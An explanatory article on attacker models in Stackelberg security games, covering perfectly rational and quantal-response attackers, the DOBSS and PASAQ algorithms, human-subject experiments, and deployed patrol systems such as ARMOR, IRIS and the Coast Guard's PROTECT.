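# Attacker models in security games, from perfect to bounded rationality

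## Patrol games with a perfectly rational attacker

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of how to protect many places with few guards. A defender, such as an airport police force, decides how often a guard will stand at each place, then draws each day's schedule at random to match those frequencies over time. An attacker watches long enough to learn the frequencies and then chooses one place to attack. The model is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm commits first and a rival responds.

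Security agencies in the United States have used security games to plan patrols since 2007, when police at Los Angeles International Airport began using them to place road checkpoints. The Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard followed, and researchers later adapted the games to protect wildlife from poachers. Each plan depends on a prediction of what the attacker will do. The first systems assumed an attacker who always picks the best target available. Later ones assumed an attacker who makes mistakes, or estimated the attacker's habits from data. The same choice of attacker model now arises outside physical security. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) proposes using the games to decide where auditors of AI systems should spend their limited time.

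### The game

The defender has a set of targets and a smaller number of guards. The coverage of a target is the probability that a guard is there when the attack comes. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the attack meets a guard and one for each side if it does not. A guard at the attacked target must leave the defender better off and the attacker worse off than no guard would (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*). One side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

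Guards at other targets make no difference to the outcome. An attack on Terminal 1 that meets no patrol does the same harm whether the police were at Terminal 2 or Terminal 3 that morning, to take an example from Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*. The defender can therefore describe a whole plan by giving one coverage figure per target. If a target has coverage c, an attack on it has an expected value to either side of

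c × (payoff with a guard) + (1 − c) × (payoff without a guard),

where each side uses its own payoffs.

The defender moves first and commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker observes these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day, and then picks a target. A perfectly rational attacker always chooses the target with the highest expected value to the attacker.

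A game with two targets and one guard is small enough to solve by hand. The guard is at target A with probability x and at target B with probability 1 − x.

| Target | Attacker, no guard | Attacker, guard present | Defender, no guard | Defender, guard present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | −10 | 2 |
| B | 8 | −4 | −2 | 2 |

B is the more tempting target, but an attack on A when it is unguarded hurts the defender five times as much as an attack on B when it is unguarded. For example, B might be a landmark that would bring the attacker publicity, and A might be a fuel depot.

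To the attacker, A is worth 4 − 8x and B is worth −4 + 12x. The attacker therefore prefers A when x is below 0.40 and B when x is above it; at exactly 0.40, both are worth 0.80. The defender expects 12x − 10 from an attack on A and 2 − 4x from an attack on B. The defender would much rather face an attack on B, which requires x to be at least 0.40. Raising x further would leave B less guarded when the attack comes there, so the defender chooses x = 0.40 and expects a result of 0.40.

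### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

This solution is the game's strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender's best commitment against a perfectly rational attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. The tie-breaking rule is important here because the attacker is indifferent between A and B at x = 0.40, and an attack on A would give the defender −5.20.

The usual defence of the rule is that the defender can break the tie with a tiny shift in coverage. At x = 0.41, B is worth 0.92 to the attacker and A only 0.72, and the defender expects 0.36. At x = 0.401, the defender expects 0.396. Smaller shifts bring the defender's expected payoff arbitrarily close to 0.40 while keeping B strictly the attacker's best target. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) gives this as the standard argument and notes that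 all the systems deployed up to then had used the concept.

The favourable rule also has a technical advantage. Every Stackelberg game has a strong equilibrium, but some have no weak Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the attacker breaks ties against the defender. The two-target game has no weak equilibrium because, when ties go against the defender, x = 0.40 yields −5.20, and any plan with x above 0.40 can be improved slightly by moving x closer to 0.40, so no plan is best.

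However, the small-shift argument works only if the defender can move coverage between the tied targets, and Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) pointed out that constraints on how guards can be assigned may prevent this. Suppose that two flights are equally attractive to an attacker and that a marshal who flies out on one always returns on the other. The coverage of the two flights rises and falls together, so the tie remains at every level of coverage. A planner who expects the attacker to choose the flight where an attack would do less harm cannot make that happen. The full paper, *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2019), proposed an alternative equilibrium that relies only on outcomes the defender can induce, and showed that the strong equilibrium can guarantee the defender far less.

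The defender gains from moving first, even though the attacker sees the plan. If both sides chose at the same time, the two-target game would have a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. The guard would still be at A with probability 0.40, but the attacker would go to A a quarter of the time, and the defender's expected payoff would be −1. When the attacker can see the plan, the defender can guard A with probability slightly above 0.40, which makes B the attacker's better choice. Jain and colleagues cite a general proof by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that being able to commit to a randomized plan never lowers the first mover's equilibrium payoff.

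### Computing the equilibrium

Larger games are harder to solve because the defender's result jumps whenever the attacker switches targets. A method that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006 avoids this problem by fixing the attacker's target in advance. For each target, a linear program (an optimization in which the objective and the constraints are all linear) finds the defender's best plan if the attack comes there, provided that no other target is worth more to the attacker. The defender then adopts the best of these plans. In the two-target game, the best plan for A, with x at most 0.40, gives the defender −5.20. The best plan for B, with x at least 0.40, gives the defender 0.40, so the defender adopts B's plan. The condition on the attacker's choice permits ties, which builds the favourable tie-breaking rule into the calculation.

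This method slows down badly when the defender is unsure who the attacker is. The Los Angeles police wanted a plan that accounted for several kinds of adversary, from well-financed terrorists to amateurs, so the designers used a Bayesian version of the game, in which each type of attacker has its own payoffs and probability of appearing. To apply the one-program-per-target method, a planner must first merge all the types into one artificial attacker, and each of this attacker's options specifies what every type would do. In the airport's dog-patrol game, each type had eight options: seven terminals and no attack. With four types, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 combined options, each of which needs its own linear program.

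Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced an algorithm called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver) that makes the merging unnecessary. DOBSS handles the whole problem as a single optimization. For each type of attacker there is a variable q for every target, equal to 1 for the target that type attacks and 0 for the rest, and a number a that stands for the best value the type can obtain. The following condition must hold for every target j:

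0 ≤ a − (value of j to the attacker) ≤ (1 − q for target j) × M,

where M is a very large number. The left-hand inequality makes a at least as large as the value of every target. The right-hand inequality has no effect where q is 0, because M is so large. Where q is 1, it forces a down to the value of the chosen target. Both can hold only if the chosen target is the attacker's best, so the assumption of perfect rationality sits inside the program as a constraint. The program then maximizes the defender's expected result, weighting each attacker type by its probability. That objective contains products of patrol probabilities and q variables, and substituting a new variable for each product turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve.

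The speedup was large enough to matter in practice. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues tested both methods on a week of dog-patrol games from the airport, with 784 possible police deployments. The older method did not finish within 20 minutes when there were more than two attacker types. DOBSS solved the games with all four types within 80 seconds.

### ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS

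ARMOR, the Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes, was the first deployed system. From August 2007 it chose which inbound roads at Los Angeles airport would have checkpoints, and from November it also assigned dog teams to terminals. The police had previously alternated their checkpoints, so a road with a checkpoint one day had none the next, and a patient observer could have noticed this pattern. ARMOR used DOBSS to compute the best probabilities and drew a schedule from them at random. Officers could force or forbid a checkpoint at a particular time, and the software warned them when an override went strongly against the computed probabilities.

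Security experts supplied the payoffs, which depended on the damage an attack by a given road could do, the attacker's capability, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch someone passing through it. That chance falls as traffic gets heavier. The game in ARMOR was not zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain did not have to equal the other's loss. Even an attacker whom the police catch may gain something from the publicity.

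While an airport has a handful of terminals to protect, the Federal Air Marshal Service has to consider tens of thousands of flights a day, and each marshal can cover only a tour, a sequence of flights that fits together in time and ends back home. In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues described the software built for this task, Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling, which the service put into limited use on international flights in October 2009. DOBSS would have had to list every combination of tours, so IRIS used a different program, ERASER-C, which assigns a probability to each tour. For three marshals and 20 targets grouped into ten fixed pairs, this shortens the list from 120 combinations to 10 entries. The software also needed payoffs for every flight, and one week of flights to a single region required 10,284 payoffs for 2,571 flights. Tsai and colleagues instead asked officials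 to score general attributes of flights, which took 114 numbers, and calculated the payoffs from those.

IRIS models a perfectly rational attacker who chooses single flights against a defender who chooses tours. Treating whole tours as the targets would have been simpler, but Tsai and colleagues explained why this fails. Suppose one tour has two flights of middling value, and another pairs an extremely valuable flight with a nearly worthless one. If the attacker must choose a tour, the two can seem equally attractive, and the planner will cover them equally. A real attacker does not need to fly a marshal's tour and would attack the valuable flight.

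GUARDS, designed for the Transportation Security Administration, gave the attacker more options still. The agency protects more than 400 airports and at each divides its staff among many activities, such as screening cargo, checking employees and patrolling the perimeter. In GUARDS the attacker chooses an area of the airport and which activities to circumvent, and each activity circumvented lowers the attacker's payoff. Pita, Tambe and colleagues, in *GUARDS*, rejected a model in which each area faces one generic threat that becomes less likely to succeed as activities are added. Under that model officers would always run the activities with the best detection rates, and anyone watching would learn to avoid them. If staff only ever screened passengers, for example, the attacker could put a bomb in a suitcase. The designers grouped interchangeable activities to keep the game small and solved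 it with DOBSS. In 2011 the agency was testing the system at one undisclosed airport.

### Why the designers assumed perfect rationality

The designers assumed a perfectly rational attacker mainly because they expected terrorists to study a target before attacking it, and someone who does that will presumably use what they learn. Jain and colleagues also objected to patrol methods that weight each location by its history of incidents, because an intelligent attacker would see where the resulting patrols were thin and go there next.

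Information about attackers was scarce. Jain and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have got the attackers' payoffs from the attackers, but this was impossible, so experts estimated them from intelligence. Without a record of attackers' choices, researchers also could not estimate how often or in what way attackers choose badly. Assuming perfect rationality has the practical advantage of not needing that estimate, because the attacker's choice follows from the payoffs.

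The Transportation Security Administration wanted a guarantee that its plan was optimal. The designers of GUARDS found that a fast method with good average results was not enough, because officials might then be unable to justify any particular plan. DOBSS could guarantee an optimal plan, but only for the payoffs and attacker model it was given. The designers said a system must make this dependence clear.

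The designers allowed for uncertainty only about what the attacker wants. ARMOR's several attacker types have different payoffs, but each chooses perfectly. Pita and colleagues varied the mix of two types and found that the best checkpoint probabilities hardly changed while the share of either type stayed between 10 and 90 percent. This suggests that the guess at the mix need not be exact, but it does not test the assumption that each type chooses perfectly. Jain and colleagues' simulations, which compared ARMOR's dog patrols with uniformly random ones, do not test it either, because the simulated attacker also chose optimally and broke ties in the defender's favour.

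Yang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on these systems, later called the assumption a reasonable starting point for a first generation. But they noted that a plan based on it may hold up poorly against attackers who decide differently, and that such a plan cannot exploit the known weaknesses of human decision-making.

### Perfect rationality and the worst case

Kim and colleagues describe the perfectly rational attacker in these games as very strong. In a zero-sum game, a plan made for this attacker will do at least as well against a weaker one, because the attacker's best target is the defender's worst, so any mistake by the attacker can only help the defender.

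The maximin allocation maximizes the defender's worst-case expected payoff across all targets. It uses only the defender's payoffs. In the two-target game, the defender gets 12x − 10 from an attack on A and 2 − 4x from an attack on B. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at x = 0.75, where the defender expects −1 whichever target is attacked. If the attacker's payoffs are the defender's with the signs reversed, the game is zero-sum. The attacker is then indifferent between the targets at x = 0.75, and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium also gives the defender −1.

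With the original payoffs the two plans are far apart:

| Plan | x | Defender's result if B is attacked | Defender's result if A is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.40 | 0.40 | −5.20 |
| Maximin | 0.75 | −1 | −1 |

Against a perfectly rational attacker who breaks ties as assumed, maximin earns the defender 1.40 less than the equilibrium plan. Against an attacker who chooses between the targets with equal probability, the equilibrium plan averages −2.40 and maximin gets −1. The two plans do equally well against an attacker who goes to A one time in four. An attacker with no skill can therefore do this defender more harm than a perfectly rational one, because the equilibrium plan guards A lightly on the prediction that nobody will go there.

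The prediction can fail even if the attacker reasons flawlessly. Suppose the defender has shifted to x = 0.41 to break the tie, but the experts overestimated the appeal of B, and an unguarded attack there is worth 7 to the attacker rather than 8. Attacking B then has an expected value of 0.51 to the attacker, while attacking A has an expected value of 0.72. A perfectly rational attacker therefore chooses A, and the defender's expected result is −5.08. Maximin avoids this error because it doesn't use the attacker's payoffs. ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS all used payoffs that were not zero-sum, which their designers thought realistic, so the error could affect all three.

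The other failure occurs when the attacker knows the payoffs but still doesn't choose the best target. Pita, John and colleagues observed in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* that people may not notice small differences in expected value. At x = 0.41, with the payoffs exactly as the experts gave them, an attacker who picks A over B lowers his own expected value by only 0.20 but the defender's by 5.44.

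## Quantal response, a model of an attacker who makes mistakes

Quantal response is a model in which attackers are more likely to choose better targets but don't always choose the best one. The more a mistake reduces their payoff, the less often they make it, so a planner should expect some attackers to make small mistakes.

### The formula

Let Uᵢ be the expected value of target i to the attacker, given the coverage. The attacker picks target i with probability

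exp(λUᵢ) / [exp(λU₁) + exp(λU₂) + … + exp(λUₙ)],

where exp(z) is the number e raised to the power z, and the sum runs over all n targets. This is the logit formula. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the attacker responds to differences in value. At λ = 0 every term equals 1, so the attacker chooses among the targets at random. As λ goes to infinity, the term for the best target outgrows the others and its probability approaches 1, which gives the perfectly rational attacker. If two targets tie for best, however, the formula splits the attacks equally between them at every value of λ. It never breaks a tie in the defender's favour.

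The attacker's choice depends only on the differences in value between targets. With λ = 0.76, an attacker prefers a target worth one point more by odds of about two to one, and a target worth five points more by about 45 to one. λ has meaning only relative to the payoff scale, so a planner who doubled every payoff would have to halve λ to predict the same behaviour.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace the idea of quantal response to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter. People seldom erred when one light was much brighter, but came close to guessing when the two were nearly equal. Psychologists explained this by supposing that a person perceives each light's true intensity plus a random error and reports whichever light seems brighter.

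In random utility theory, economists applied the same reasoning to choices between options of different value. If the errors are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula exactly, and a larger λ corresponds to smaller errors. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended the theory to games.

The errors can be the attacker's miscalculations, but they can also represent things the attacker cares about that the modeller left out, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. The formula can therefore allow for experts who misjudge the attacker's payoffs as well as for an attacker who misjudges the targets. But it treats both kinds of error as random scatter around the planner's figures, so it won't correct for experts who consistently overrate the appeal of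 landmarks.

In McKelvey and Palfrey's equilibrium, every player makes errors and allows for the errors of the others, so an analyst has to find choice probabilities for all the players that are consistent with one another. A security game is simpler because only the attacker makes errors. The defender chooses with the help of software, and Yang and colleagues noted that adding random errors to that choice could only hurt the defender. The attacker sees the coverage and doesn't need to guess how the defender reasons. Yang and colleagues therefore set aside level-k models, which describe how many steps ahead people think about each other and predict behaviour well when both sides move at once. The attacker is instead modelled by a fixed response curve that gives the attack probabilities for any coverage, and the defender looks for the coverage with the best result given those probabilities.

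### The two-target game with a noisy attacker

In the two-target game, B is worth 20x − 8 more than A to the attacker, so the attacker chooses A with probability

1 / [1 + exp(λ(20x − 8))].

At x = 0.40 the attacker values both targets equally, so half the attacks go to A, and the defender's expected payoff is −2.40 instead of the hoped-for 0.40. Moving to x = 0.41 would be enough to send a perfectly rational attacker to B. With λ = 0.76, it lowers the share of attacks on A only from 50 to 46 percent and raises the defender's expected payoff to −2.15.

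A larger shift drives more attackers away from A but leaves B with less protection. The two effects balance at about x = 0.57, where 7 percent of attacks go to A and the defender's expected payoff is −0.48.

| Plan | x | Perfectly rational attacker | Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | Random attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.40 | 0.40 | −2.40 | −2.40 |
| Best plan for λ = 0.76 | 0.57 | −0.28 | −0.48 | −1.72 |
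| Maximin | 0.75 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Planning for the noisy attacker lowers the defender's payoff by 0.68 if the attacker is perfectly rational, and raises it by 1.92 if the attacker is as noisy as assumed. A modest error in λ matters little. If the true value is 0.55, the best plan is x = 0.60 with a payoff of −0.64, and a defender who stays at x = 0.57 gets −0.66. A large error matters more, since maximin does better than the quantal response plan against an attacker who chooses at random.

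### Computing the plan

A planner can try every x when there are two targets, but needs an algorithm when there are hundreds. The earlier approach of fixing the attacker's target and solving a linear program no longer works, because a noisy attacker may strike any target.

The defender's expected result is now an average over all targets, weighted by the attack probabilities. Since those probabilities share a denominator, the result is a fraction N/D. D is the sum of the terms exp(λUᵢ), and N is the same sum with each term multiplied by the defender's expected result at that target. Moving a guard to one target changes the attack probabilities at every target. This fraction is a non-convex function, so it can have several peaks, and a program that climbs from its starting point may stop at one that isn't the highest.

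The first algorithm, Best Response to Quantal Response (BRQR), reduces this risk by searching from many random plans. It improves each one until no small change helps. Yang and colleagues used 300 starts and kept the best plan found. More starts make it more likely that one of them reaches the highest peak, but the method can't confirm that any has.

Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, replaced the climb with a binary search for the defender's best result. Each step tests whether any plan can give the defender at least some number r. Because D is always positive, N/D is at least r exactly when rD − N is zero or less, so the algorithm looks for the plan that minimizes rD − N. If the minimum is zero or less, the defender can achieve r and the search tries a higher r; otherwise it tries a lower one. Each test halves the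 range that contains the best result.

In the two-target game with λ = 0.76, guarding each target half the time yields −0.72, and no plan can yield more than 2, so the search can start between those values. The first three midpoints, 0.64, −0.04 and −0.38, are not achievable, but the fourth, −0.55, is. Testing nine midpoints in all narrows the range to less than 0.01 around the true optimum of −0.48.

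Each question is easier than the original problem because it involves no division. The expression rD − N is a sum with one term per target, and each term depends only on that target's coverage. At coverage c, the term combines two curves, exp(−βc) and c × exp(−βc), where β is λ times the gap between the attacker's two payoffs at the target. These curves still make the problem non-convex.

PASAQ (Piecewise linear Approximation of optimal Strategy Against Quantal response) replaces each curve with K straight segments. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 make sure the segments fill in order. With ten segments, for example, a coverage of 0.25 fills the first two and half of the third. The question then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, as in DOBSS.

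Yang and colleagues proved that PASAQ's plan falls short of the best possible result by at most

2C₁/K + (C₂ + 1)ε,

where ε is the width of the range at which the search stops, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the payoffs and λ. A planner can make the error as small as desired by using more segments and a narrower range. The constants can be enormous, though. With payoffs between −10 and 10 and λ = 0.76, C₂ can exceed three billion, so the bound is no help in deciding how many segments are enough.

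The same paper introduced an exact method, GOSAQ, which changes the variables so that each problem it solves has only one local minimum and the solver cannot get stuck at a worse solution. In simulations, PASAQ's plans were almost as good as GOSAQ's when PASAQ used more than ten segments. BRQR's plans were worse than either, and the gap grew with the number of targets. Raising the number of BRQR's starting points from 20 to 100 helped very little.

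GOSAQ loses its guarantee and slows down exponentially when guards can't be assigned freely, as with air marshals who must fly connected tours. PASAQ keeps the same error bound, and it solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 possible assignments in under four minutes. However, it needs a complete list of those assignments and handles only one type of attacker. Yang (2012), in *Designing Better Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, left both limits to future work. PASAQ became the core of the Coast Guard's patrol planner for Boston, which An and colleagues believed to be the first use of quantal response in real security work.

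### Experiments with human attackers

Researchers at the University of Southern California and their colleagues built an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure" to find out whether quantal response plans do better against people. The player is the attacker and chooses one of eight gates, like the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. Three guards protect the gates. For each gate, the screen shows the probability that it is guarded, the reward for opening it if it is unguarded and the penalty for getting caught.

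In the first study, *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011), 40 people each played 35 games, facing plans from five methods on seven payoff tables. Players won or lost real money and learned their results only at the end, so that they could not adjust to the plans as they went.

The five methods included BRQR; DOBSS, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker; and COBRA, which guards against any attacker choice close to the best one. The other two, BRPT and RPT, drew on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. It holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, and that a loss hurts them roughly twice as much as an equal gain pleases them. Both methods use these rules to compute a "prospect" for each gate in place of its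 expected value. BRPT assumes that the attacker always picks the gate with the highest prospect, while RPT allows for any gate with a prospect near the highest and prepares for the worst of those choices.

In 2013, Yang and colleagues reported a larger version that added maximin and used new players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They said 80 to 91 people played each game. Each player received 50 cents, plus or minus one cent per point, and earned an average bonus of $1.45 for 40 games.

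The researchers chose λ for BRQR by maximum likelihood, which selects the value that makes the players' recorded choices most probable. The logarithm of that probability has a single peak as λ varies, so the search can't stop at a lower one. At the peak, the gates the formula predicts have the same average expected value as the gates people chose. Data from an earlier experiment by Pita's group gave λ = 0.76, and a preliminary round with 80 online players gave 0.55. The researchers tested plans based on both values, and the two performed about equally well, much as they do in the two-target game.

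The next table compares the λ = 0.76 plan with the alternatives. It shows the number of payoff tables in which BRQR gave the defender a significantly better average result, at the 5 percent level.

| Rival plan | Assumed attacker | Payoff tables won by BRQR |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No prediction | 7 of 7 |
| DOBSS | Picks the highest expected value | 6 of 7 |
| COBRA | Picks a near-best target | 4 of 7 |
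| BRPT, published parameters | Picks the highest prospect | 6 of 7 |
| BRPT, refitted parameters | Picks the highest prospect | 6 of 7 |
| RPT, published parameters | Picks a near-highest prospect | 4 of 7 |
| RPT, refitted parameters | Picks a near-highest prospect | 6 of 7 |

None of the rivals beat BRQR significantly in any payoff table.

One of the seven games shows why the DOBSS plans did badly. The DOBSS plan left all eight gates nearly tied, each worth about one point to the attacker. Under the rule that ties are broken in the defender's favour, every attacker should have gone to gate 2, where the defender's expected score was 5.80. Only 11 percent of players chose it. The largest group, 27 percent, went to gate 8, which had no guard and guaranteed one point. The defender's average score, calculated from the published coverage and choices, was −0.15, hardly better than the −0.19 from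 maximin and well below the 1.27 from BRQR.

These results probably overstate the difference a planner would see in a typical game. The researchers generated 1,000 random payoff tables, sorted them into four groups and discarded about three quarters because the methods' plans were too similar. They took one table from each group and reused three from the earlier experiment. This was a sensible way to tell the models apart, but it favours games where the choice of model matters.

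The players also differed from real attackers. They were online workers playing for cents, and they saw the exact coverage. Pita, Yang and colleagues examined the assumption of exact observation in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, because real attackers may observe patrols imperfectly.

### Why the prospect theory plans failed

Prospect theory predicted which gate players would choose slightly worse than perfect rationality did, despite decades of evidence for it as a description of how people choose between gambles. Players chose the gate with the highest expected value 33 percent of the time and the gate with the highest prospect 29 percent of the time. Refitting the theory's four parameters to the preliminary data, by trying 320,000 combinations, left its figure at 29 percent in the new games.

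Quantal response predicted the most popular gate in the same 33 percent of cases as perfect rationality, because it always gives the highest probability to the gate with the highest expected value. It was better at predicting how attacks would be spread across the gates. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares of attacks, where zero is a perfect match. The distance was 0.23 for quantal response with λ = 0.76, against 0.76 for perfect rationality and 0.81 for prospect theory. Any model that puts all its weight on one gate will score badly on this measure when people choose different gates, but the measure still matters because a defender's losses depend on how attacks are spread.

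This suggests that the BRPT plans failed largely because they allowed for only one choice of target by the attacker. RPT, which uses the same psychology but allows for several choices, did about as well as BRQR in three of the seven payoff tables with the published parameters. But RPT treated each target as either plausible or implausible. In one game it left a gate almost unguarded because the gate offered the attacker a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10. About 10 percent of players chose that gate anyway, and the defender lost 6 for each unguarded attack there. Quantal response assigns every target some probability of attack, so BRQR put a guard there 16 percent of the time.

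The players consistently chose the least guarded gate more often than quantal response predicts from its expected value. Yang and colleagues added a term to the formula that gives this gate extra weight, and tested the resulting plans on four more payoff tables. In two of them, the defender would lose 6 or more from a successful attack on the gate that BRQR guarded least. More than 10 percent of players chose that gate under the BRQR plans. Nobody chose it under the new plans, which guarded it more, and the defender did significantly better. In the other two tables, the defender would lose only 1 from an attack on the least guarded gate, and the plans performed about equally well.

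### What the model rules out

Haile and colleagues proved that quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of behaviour in a game, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen and the modeller is free to pick the distribution of the errors. Requiring only that the errors on different options be independent, or only that they all have the same distribution, does not change this result. A good fit is therefore evidence for the model only if the modeller restricts the errors more than either condition does alone, because otherwise the model could not have fitted badly.

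Goeree and colleagues gave a simple method for choosing errors to produce a desired result, and it works in the two-target game. At x = 0.57, B is worth 3.4 points more than A to the attacker. Suppose the attacker judges B correctly but overrates A by 4 points 90 percent of the time and underrates it by 36 points the other 10 percent. The error averages zero, but the attacker chooses A, the worse target, 90 percent of the time.

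Responding to an earlier draft of the proof, Goeree and colleagues agreed that the general theory needs restrictions and proposed placing them on the choice probabilities themselves. In what they called a regular quantal response, every option has some chance of being chosen, better options have a greater chance, improving an option raises its chance, and the probabilities change without jumps as the payoffs change. The logit formula satisfies all four conditions, but the rigged attacker breaks the rule that better options have a greater chance.

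The plans in the security experiments used the logit formula with a single λ, which is much more restrictive than the general theory. Haile and colleagues note that such a model may rule out little in a game with two options. At x = 0.57, for instance, every share of attacks on A below one half matches some λ. With eight gates, however, a single λ must fit seven independent shares. Yang and colleagues also estimated λ from one group of players and used it to predict another group's choices, including choices against plans the first group had never seen. This was a real test of the model, although the payoff tables were the same. The extra attacks on thinly guarded gates show that the model can fail such a test, and later experiments found games in which it fits poorly.

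The logit formula makes definite predictions because it assumes that the attacker's errors are independent across targets and have the same distribution, which may not be true of real errors. Suppose two terminals are equally attractive, so that each draws half the attacks. If the planner lists the first terminal's two entrances as separate targets, each worth as much as the whole terminal, the formula predicts that two thirds of the attacks will be on that terminal, even though nothing about it has changed. An attacker who overrates one entrance will probably overrate the other as well, which the formula cannot represent.

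Using a single λ also assumes that all attackers are equally careful. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, develops a version in which λ differs between players. The two-target game shows why this can matter. Suppose half the attackers are perfectly rational and half choose at random. At x = 0.57, a quarter of all attacks go to A, and a planner who fits one λ to these attacks gets 0.32. The fitted formula predicts that raising x to 0.75 will cut A's share to 9 percent. The true share would stay at a quarter, because the rational attackers already avoid A and the random ones ignore the coverage.

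## Port patrols in Boston and the PROTECT system

In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began using PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism) to plan its security patrols in Boston Harbor. PROTECT was the first deployed security system to assume that attackers make mistakes. The Coast Guard has too few boats to watch any part of the port around the clock, and anyone on shore can see the patrols.

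Coast Guard analysts came across ARMOR while looking for a way to randomize patrols, according to Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*. They considered every US port as a test site and chose Boston for its simple, confined geography and its mix of infrastructure. *From airports to ocean* (2011) reported that a two-month trial began on April 4 that year.

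### From risk scores to a patrol schedule

Contracted risk analysts scored each target in the port for the economic damage, injuries and deaths an attack could cause. The resulting payoffs ranged from −10 to 5 for the defender and from −5 to 10 for the attacker.

The designers first treated each target as a separate stop that a boat could reach from almost any other. This required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and ignored that a crew can often watch several targets at once. It also looked like an attempt to micromanage the crews. After hearing from the crews, the designers grouped neighbouring targets into nine patrol areas.

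In each area, a crew can query, observe or pass through. A longer activity is more likely to stop an attack but leaves less time for other areas, so PROTECT gives each activity an effectiveness, the probability that it would stop an attack on a target there. Shieh, An and colleagues give an example in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* in which the effectiveness is 0.5, and the defender gains 150 from stopping an attack and loses 50 if it succeeds. The defender's expected payoff is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50.

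The software calculates a target's coverage by multiplying each patrol's probability by its effectiveness at the target and adding up the results. A target that every patrol protects with an effectiveness of 0.3 therefore has the same coverage as one that 30 percent of patrols protect perfectly.

Every patrol must start and end at the base and stay within a time limit. The software lists all the routes and activities that meet these conditions, and the list grows very quickly as patrols get longer. To shorten it, the software first merges schedules into one "compact strategy" if they differ only in the order of visits or in activities other than the most effective one in each area, since these differences don't affect the payoffs. It then discards any compact strategy that another matches or beats at every target.

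Shieh and colleagues illustrate this with three areas and two activities, one longer and more effective than the other. Six schedules merge into three compact strategies:

- the short activity in areas 1 and 2
- the long activity in area 1 and the short one in area 2
- the short activity in all three areas

The software can discard the strategy that uses only the short activity in areas 1 and 2, because switching to the long activity in area 1 gives better protection there and the same protection elsewhere. For patrols of up to 90 minutes in Boston, discarding such strategies cut memory use from 540 megabytes to 20 and running time from 30 seconds to 11. For longer patrols, the full list of strategies was too large to use.

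PASAQ, the approximate method for planning against quantal response, then calculates how often to use each compact strategy. PROTECT expands each strategy into all the full schedules that match it and gives those schedules equal probability, which makes the order of visits as hard to predict as possible. It then draws a schedule and a starting hour for each day. In one sample, the boat leaves the base at 3 p.m., visits areas 5, 6, 8 and 9, and comes back the same way. The next day it leaves at 3 a.m.

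Some users doubted that the schedules were random. One pointed out that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test. But a program that draws 60 starting times from 24 equally likely hours will miss about two of those hours on average. Another user asked why one area appeared so often in the schedules. Its payoff was about ten times that of the areas the boats rarely visited.

The attacker in this game chooses a target but not a time, so the model doesn't cover someone who sees the boat return to base and attacks soon afterwards. An and colleagues left this kind of real-time surveillance to future work.

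### Setting λ without attack data

The designers replaced the perfectly rational attacker with a quantal response model because of evidence from the laboratory games and advice from Coast Guard headquarters. They needed a value for the model's rationality parameter, λ, but had no attacks from which to estimate it. Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reports that the researchers found historical data sorely lacking for both airports and ports.

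An and colleagues began by ruling out the extremes of λ = 0 and infinity. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random, while one with λ = 4 concentrated on a single target. Coast Guard specialists in terrorist behaviour advised using a broad range, so the team chose 0.5 to 4. When one target is worth one point more than another, an attacker with λ = 0.5 is about 1.6 times as likely to choose it, and one with λ = 4 is about 55 times as likely.

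The team then computed the best plan for each of several values of λ and tested each plan against attackers from across the range, with all values equally likely. PROTECT used λ = 1.5 because the plan for that value had the highest average result. At 1.5 the odds are about 4.5 to one, so the assumed terrorist is more careful than the players in the laboratory games, whose payoffs were on a roughly similar scale.

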